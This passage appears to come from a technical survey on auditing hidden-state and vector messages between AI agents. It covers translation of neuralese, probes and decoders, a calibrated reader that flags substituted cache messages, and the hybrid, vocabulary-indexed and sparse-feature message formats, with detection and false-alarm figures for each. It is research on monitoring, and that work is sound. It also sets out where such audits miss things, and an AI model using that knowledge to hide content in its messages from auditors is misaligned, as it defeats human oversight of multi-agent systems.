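| "not red" | 10% | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.37 |

Matching by situation picks "go", the most common phrase, which says nothing about the target. Matching by belief picks "blue".

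Andreas and colleagues also considered defining a message's meaning by the action it causes, and gave an example of how this can mislead. One language has a word for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. A listener who speaks the second language has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape. The only translation of "hexagon" that guarantees the right lever is "few", although a hexagon has many sides. A translator that optimised for the right lever would therefore give the listener a false belief. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents, which is also what an auditor needs.

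The loss in score from this choice is bounded. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that if $q \le D$, a rational listener loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ by relying on the translation. In the example above, the bound is 0.03 for "blue" but 0.86 for "not red", where it guarantees almost nothing.

### How well the translations worked

Andreas and colleagues tested the translations by having a listener read a message and decide which of two situations the speaker had been in, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results from *Translating Neuralese* for picking out a target colour, picking out a target photograph of a bird, and the driving game.

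| Listener and message | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reading another agent's vector | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Model of a person reading a human phrase | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Model of a person reading a vector translated by belief | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Model of a person reading a vector translated by situation | 72% | 57% | 45% |

For colours and birds, translated vectors were about as informative as people's own phrases. In the driving game, another agent could tell the situations apart from the vectors 85% of the time, but the translations were only slightly better than guessing, so translation lost most of the information in the vectors.

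The listener in the last three rows is a simple model fitted to human data. It matched people's judgements 83% of the time for colours and 77% in the other two games, so the scores only approximate how well people would understand the translations.

The researchers also paired agents with human drivers by replaying recorded games. Each recording repeated a person's moves and messages regardless of what the agent sent, so the test covered only translation from English into vectors. The agent and the recorded driver completed 67% of games with either kind of translation, compared with 64% with random translations. Pairs of agents completed 71%, and pairs of people 77%.

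The choice of phrases is also narrow. In the driving game, players could use at most three words, and the dictionary contained only messages that people had sent more than three times. If a vector encodes exact coordinates, the best available phrase may be "near the top". An auditor can avoid this loss by examining the belief $\beta$ directly, which lists the situations that the vector makes likely. But the method needs a realistic distribution of situations to sample from, which is much easier to write down for a small grid than for two language models discussing a contract.

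### Probes and decoders

Newer methods for reading messages learn from examples. A *probe* is a small network that learns to predict one property, such as the target's colour, from a model's internal state. It takes little compute to run, but it needs labelled examples and predicts only the property it was trained on. A powerful probe may also learn to compute the property itself rather than read it from the state, so researchers often check whether it does as well on an arbitrary task with the same inputs.

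Language-model decoders are more flexible. Methods such as Patchscopes insert the state into a language model, which then generates a description of it in words. LatentQA trains a decoder on states paired with questions and answers, so that an auditor can ask questions in plain language. Each question requires running another large model, and the answer may come from that model's general knowledge rather than from the message. For example, if a message concerns a patient with certain symptoms, the decoder may output the right disease whether or not the sender had identified it.

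### The Calibrated Latent Reader

*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Calibrated Latent Reader (CLR), a small transformer that takes a state, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability. It is never given the original problem or the sender's private information.

They used it to check KV-cache messages against what the sender says in public. As described earlier, Liu suggests attaching a readable statement to each latent message, which helps an auditor only if the two match. Wang and colleagues' audit works as follows:

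1. The sender reads public and private information, passes its cache to the receiver and publishes a statement.
2. A fixed procedure compresses the cache. It keeps four layers, averages groups of neighbouring positions and reduces each average to 512 numbers.
3. The auditor turns the statement into 16 factual questions whose answers follow from it.
4. CLR estimates, from the compressed cache, the probability $p_i$ of each of these expected answers.
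5. The audit score is the average of $\log p_i$. If it falls below a threshold, the auditor gets an alarm.

Suppose, in a simplified case with four questions, that the reader gives the expected answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98. The score is −0.02. Replacing the cache with one whose last fact is different might lower the fourth probability to 0.02 and the score to −0.99.

#### Setting the threshold

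The auditor sets the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which starts by scoring $n$ clean messages, ones that nobody has replaced. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$-th lowest score. With 1,000 clean messages and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is the 50th lowest score.

The guarantee assumes that a new clean message is no different in kind from the 1,000 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands among the lowest 50 is $50/1{,}001$, just under 5%. An inaccurate reader raises false alarms just as rarely, but it misses more of the substituted messages.

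The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration messages and the new ones could trade places without changing any probabilities. This fails if the operator updates the model, gives the team a new kind of task or rewrites the prompts. The auditor then has to calibrate again. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many substitutions the audit will catch.

#### Results on synthetic messages

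Wang and colleagues tested the audit on a relay between two copies of Qwen3-4B that works like LatentMAS. They generated the episodes themselves, so they knew every private fact. The episodes came in pairs that differed in one fact. In a substitution, the receiver gets the cache from the other member of the pair while the public statement stays the same. The table covers 2,000 test groups. The last two columns show how many substitutions each method caught with the threshold set for 5% or 1% false alarms.

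| Method | Facts read correctly | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that labels messages clean or substituted | – | 4.9% | – |
| Questions without the message | 50.0% | 4.3% | – |
| Linear probe | – | 21.8% | – |
| Two-layer probe | 68.3% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Attention probe | 71.0% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| CLR | 99.5% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

CLR's measured false-alarm rates were 5.07% and 0.93%, close to the intended values. The classifier did no better than chance because a substituted cache is a normal message about slightly different facts, and the substitution can be detected only by using the public statement.

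The attention probe detected more substitutions than CLR, even though it decoded far fewer facts correctly. An auditor who only needs to detect substitutions might prefer the probe, but CLR is better for finding out what the message contains.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if substitutions are rare. Suppose a team sends 100,000 messages and someone has replaced 100 of them. At the 5% setting, CLR would catch about 93 and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. At 1%, it would catch about 84 and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

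The synthetic setting also made the task easier than a real audit. The public statements followed three templates, and the reader trained on 8,000 groups of episodes with known facts. An auditor of a working system rarely has such data and has to guess in advance which facts will matter. The audit would also miss an error that appears in both the message and the statement, because it only checks whether they agree.

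#### What the reader costs

Wang and colleagues compared how much computation CLR and a 1.7-billion-parameter LatentQA decoder need, but on a different task. The states came from a version of GPT-2 that reasons in six continuous steps instead of words, and both methods had to identify the model's final answer from four options. CLR was right 76.1% of the time and the decoder 76.8%. CLR needed 437 to 648 times fewer arithmetic operations and ran 19 to 80 times faster when timed. The paper contains no such comparison for messages between agents.

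In the same setting, the researchers used conformal calibration to produce sets of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. CLR's sets included it 91.6% of the time and contained an average of 1.49 of the four options, compared with 2.16 for a two-layer probe. The researchers also moved a trained reader from one source model to another by training only an input adapter. With 100 to 300 labelled examples, this worked better than training a new reader, which suggests that auditors may not need to train a new one for every model.

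### What analysts find in hidden-state messages

A reader may be able to recover something from a message that the sender did not communicate. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (ICML 2026) shows why by analysing a team of four agents that pass hidden states while they work on mathematics, science and programming tasks. A simple linear classifier could identify the team's task almost perfectly from the hidden states alone, and the researchers could also identify which agent had produced each state.

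The states also indicated whether the answer would be correct, most clearly in the middle layers of the network. But this signal was equally strong in a single agent working alone, so it comes from the base model, not from collaboration. The agents' states largely duplicated one another and left most of the available space unused. The paper concludes that the apparent richness of the messages reflects the geometry of the base model. This fits an ablation study, *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, in which the system without any transfer between agents did about as well as the full system, or better, on mathematics and science.

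A probe trained on messages should be compared with a probe trained on a model that receives no messages. If the two do equally well, we have learned something about the model but nothing about the communication.

### Where a reading can mislead

The decoded content may have little influence on the receiver. In Wang and colleagues' relay, CLR recovered a private value from the message 99.3% of the time, but changing a private fact shifted the receiver's probability for the corresponding answer by only 13.8 percentage points. An auditor who decoded the fact might wrongly conclude that it decided the outcome. To measure the fact's influence, the auditor would have to change it and rerun the receiver, as in the replacement tests.

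The reader may also produce an answer without drawing on the message. An auditor can check for this by blanking the message and asking the same questions. Without the message, the reader in Wang and colleagues' audit got 50.0% of the yes-or-no facts and 25.3% of the private values right, which is about what guessing would give. A general-purpose decoder with knowledge of medicine or law might do well even without the message, and the auditor would then have to discount its readings. Finally, a reader that receives only a compressed version of a message can't detect differences that the compression removes.

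### Short text with vectors attached

Sending part of a message in words can make it easier to audit. In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent produces six vectors that carry its reasoning, followed by a short conclusion in text. The agent computes the vectors in latent steps like those of LatentMAS.

In the first stage of training, a single model learns the format from questions that come with a written explanation $e$ and an answer $y$. The loss has three parts:

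$$L = \alpha L_{\text{hybrid}} + \beta L_{\text{text}} + \gamma L_{\text{align}}.$$

- $L_{\text{hybrid}}$ is the error in predicting $y$ after the model has produced its own six vectors.
- $L_{\text{text}}$ is the error in writing out $e$ and then $y$ in words.
- $L_{\text{align}}$ is the distance between the model's internal states in these two cases, just before it gives the answer. Reducing it pushes the vectors to do the same job as the written explanation.

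In the second stage, agents train on dialogues in which they also receive one another's vectors. Without this stage, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 43.6%, and 22% of the outputs had the wrong format.

Mou and colleagues tested teams of three agents that debated a question over two rounds, using a one-billion-parameter language model. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight sets of questions.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time |
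|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no extra training | 46.2% | 114 | 1.3 s |
| Team using text, no extra training | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.2 s |
| Team using text and state differences, no extra training | 47.6% | 1,316 | 14.5 s |
| Trained team using text | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 s |
| Trained team using vectors until the last round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 s |
| HyLaT | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 s |

The third row is SDE, a method by Tang and colleagues (2025). The sender writes its message in full and attaches a *state delta trajectory*, a record of how its internal state changed as it wrote. An auditor still has the complete text, but the trajectory saves no tokens and did not improve accuracy in this comparison. The test comes from the paper on a competing method and used a very small model, so it may understate what SDE can do.

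HyLaT used about a seventh as many tokens as the trained text team and was 0.6 points less accurate. Most of its gain over the untrained teams comes from training, since the trained text team improved just as much. Mou and colleagues did not test a single agent with the same training, so it is unclear how much any of the trained teams gained by communicating.

HyLaT generated 72 tokens over six turns, or 12 per turn, which leaves room for little more than "My answer is B". An auditor can see when an agent changed its answer but not why. The readable part still lets HyLaT agents debate with agents that use only text.

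The evidence suggests that the text influences the receivers. When Mou and colleagues removed it from HyLaT's earlier round, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, although some of the drop may be because the agents had not trained on that format. Agents trained to use vectors until the last round scored only 1.7 points below HyLaT. Moderate noise in the vectors had little effect on HyLaT's accuracy. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the text channel, which carries the answers and is unaffected by the noise. But the result would be the same if the agents hardly used one another's vectors.

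Mou and colleagues also examined the vectors. In the second round, agents attended most to their partners' vectors when producing their own, and to a mixture of their partners' text and their own vectors when writing the answer. Vectors from the same set of questions formed clusters. The researchers caution that attention does not prove causation, and clustering by topic reveals little about the content of any one message. They acknowledge that the latent part of the messages remains opaque. They could test which part drives the receiver's answer by giving an agent the text "B" along with the vectors from a partner that had argued for C.

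### Messages indexed by vocabulary

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Comm*, attach numbers to words, so that people can read at least the labels. The sender first computes in continuous steps without writing text, then sends information about its last steps (400 in the main experiments) in two forms.

The H channel works like CIPHER, with at most ten candidate tokens in each average.

The J channel describes what was happening deeper in the sender's network. It uses the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that assigns each token $v$ a direction $b_v$ at a given layer. The lens averages, over many texts, how a small change in the layer's state affects the model's final state, and combines this with the vector that the model uses to score the token. The further a state points along $b_v$, the more inclined the model is to say $v$ later on. For a state $r$, the reading is

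$$c(v) = b_v \cdot \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

For each step, the sender transmits the 32 tokens with the highest readings, along with the readings. The receiver looks up its own directions for the same tokens, stacks them in a matrix $B$, and finds the vector $d$ that minimises

$$\lVert B d - c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert d \rVert^2.$$

This is roughly the vector that would give the same readings in the receiver's network. The receiver rescales it and adds it to its own state at a middle layer. Because the two models share only token labels, their internal states can differ in size and meaning.

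The table gives accuracy with Qwen3-8B as sender and Qwen3-4B as receiver, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Receiver alone | Text | H only | H and J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.6% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 88.2% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 67.8% | 68.3% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 39.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 54.5% |
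| MedQA (medical exams) | 69.8% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 72.2% | 71.2% | 73.5% | 76.7% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 49.3% | 61.4% | 59.7% | 62.9% |

Adding the J channel to H alone raised scores by 0.6 to 5.1 points, and the full system beat text on every benchmark. These comparisons include no score for Qwen3-8B working alone, so they don't show whether the pair is better than its stronger member. The largest gain, on GPQA-Diamond, was ten questions out of 198. When Qwen3-8B was also the receiver, the score on that benchmark was only 49.5%, five points lower than with the smaller receiver.

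J-Comm generated 19% to 75% fewer text tokens than the text team. This count excludes the sender's continuous steps, each of which requires a run of the network. The sender can take up to 32,768 of these steps, and the researchers acknowledge that they remain a large part of the total computation.

#### Does the receiver use the words?

The researchers examined two messages. In one, about a medical question on a chromosome abnormality, "apoptosis" had the third-largest total reading of any token and "inhibition" the twelfth-largest. Both terms describe the mechanism behind the correct answer, and neither appears in the question. "Apoptosis" came up at 68 of the 400 positions, compared with two in a message about a different medical question. An auditor who saw this list would have a good idea of which concepts the sender was using.

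But the receiver did not need the J channel to answer this question. It answered correctly with the right J message, with one from another question, and with none, and it explained the same mechanism each time. The other case was a counting problem about seating eight people around a square table, and its J message contained "permutations", "factorial" and "rotations". The receiver finished when it had the right J message and ran out of tokens in the other two conditions. This result is more encouraging, but it comes from a single problem.

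A broader test used Llama-3.2-3B as the receiver on GPQA-Diamond. Out of 198 questions, it answered 40 correctly alone, 71 with H only, 75 with H and the right J message, and 69 with H and a J message from another question. H accounted for most of the improvement. The content of J added about six correct answers, and the paper gives no interval for that difference.

The lists are also long. A message with 400 positions and 32 tokens at each contains 12,800 token-number pairs. All the tokens containing "apopt" made up 1.04% of the medical message's total, so a reader who picks out the relevant words ignores nearly all of it. Someone who already knows the answer will spot the relevant words more easily.

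The format makes it simple to test whether the receiver takes the words to mean what people would. An auditor could replace "apoptosis" with another token in the list, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the receiver's explanation changes. The published experiments swap whole J messages, which shows that the channel matters somewhat but not that the receiver understands the words as people do.

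### Messages made of sparse features

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each internal state using only a few of them. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to recognisable concepts, which they can name by looking at the texts that activate each feature.

Researchers can train such a dictionary on the messages of an existing system, as *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) does with 4,096 features. If 16 features are active at a position and each value takes 32 bits, a sparse message needs 16 values and 16 feature numbers of 12 bits each. The total is 704 bits, the same as a vector of 22 32-bit numbers.

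Agents can also send the sparse features themselves as messages. Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, set out to show that text loses information that language models could share. A probe identified the concept in a sparse-feature message 99.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for text, and the sparse message was 28 times smaller than the full vector. When Wenzel passed a concept through text and back, 88% of the original features disappeared and different ones took their place.

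Sparse features could also link models from different families. After Wenzel aligned the features of Llama and Mistral models with a linear map, the closest match in the other model was the right one 92% of the time. The alignment reduced performance by 3 to 10 percentage points, and nonlinear methods did better.

The feature messages matched text on tasks involving concepts in different languages but never beat it, and adding features to text brought no benefit. The probe's 19-point advantage shows that the feature messages contained more information, but this information did not help the agents do their task. Wenzel concludes that the features lost in text mostly describe the surface form of a sentence, such as its wording, rather than the meaning the task requires.
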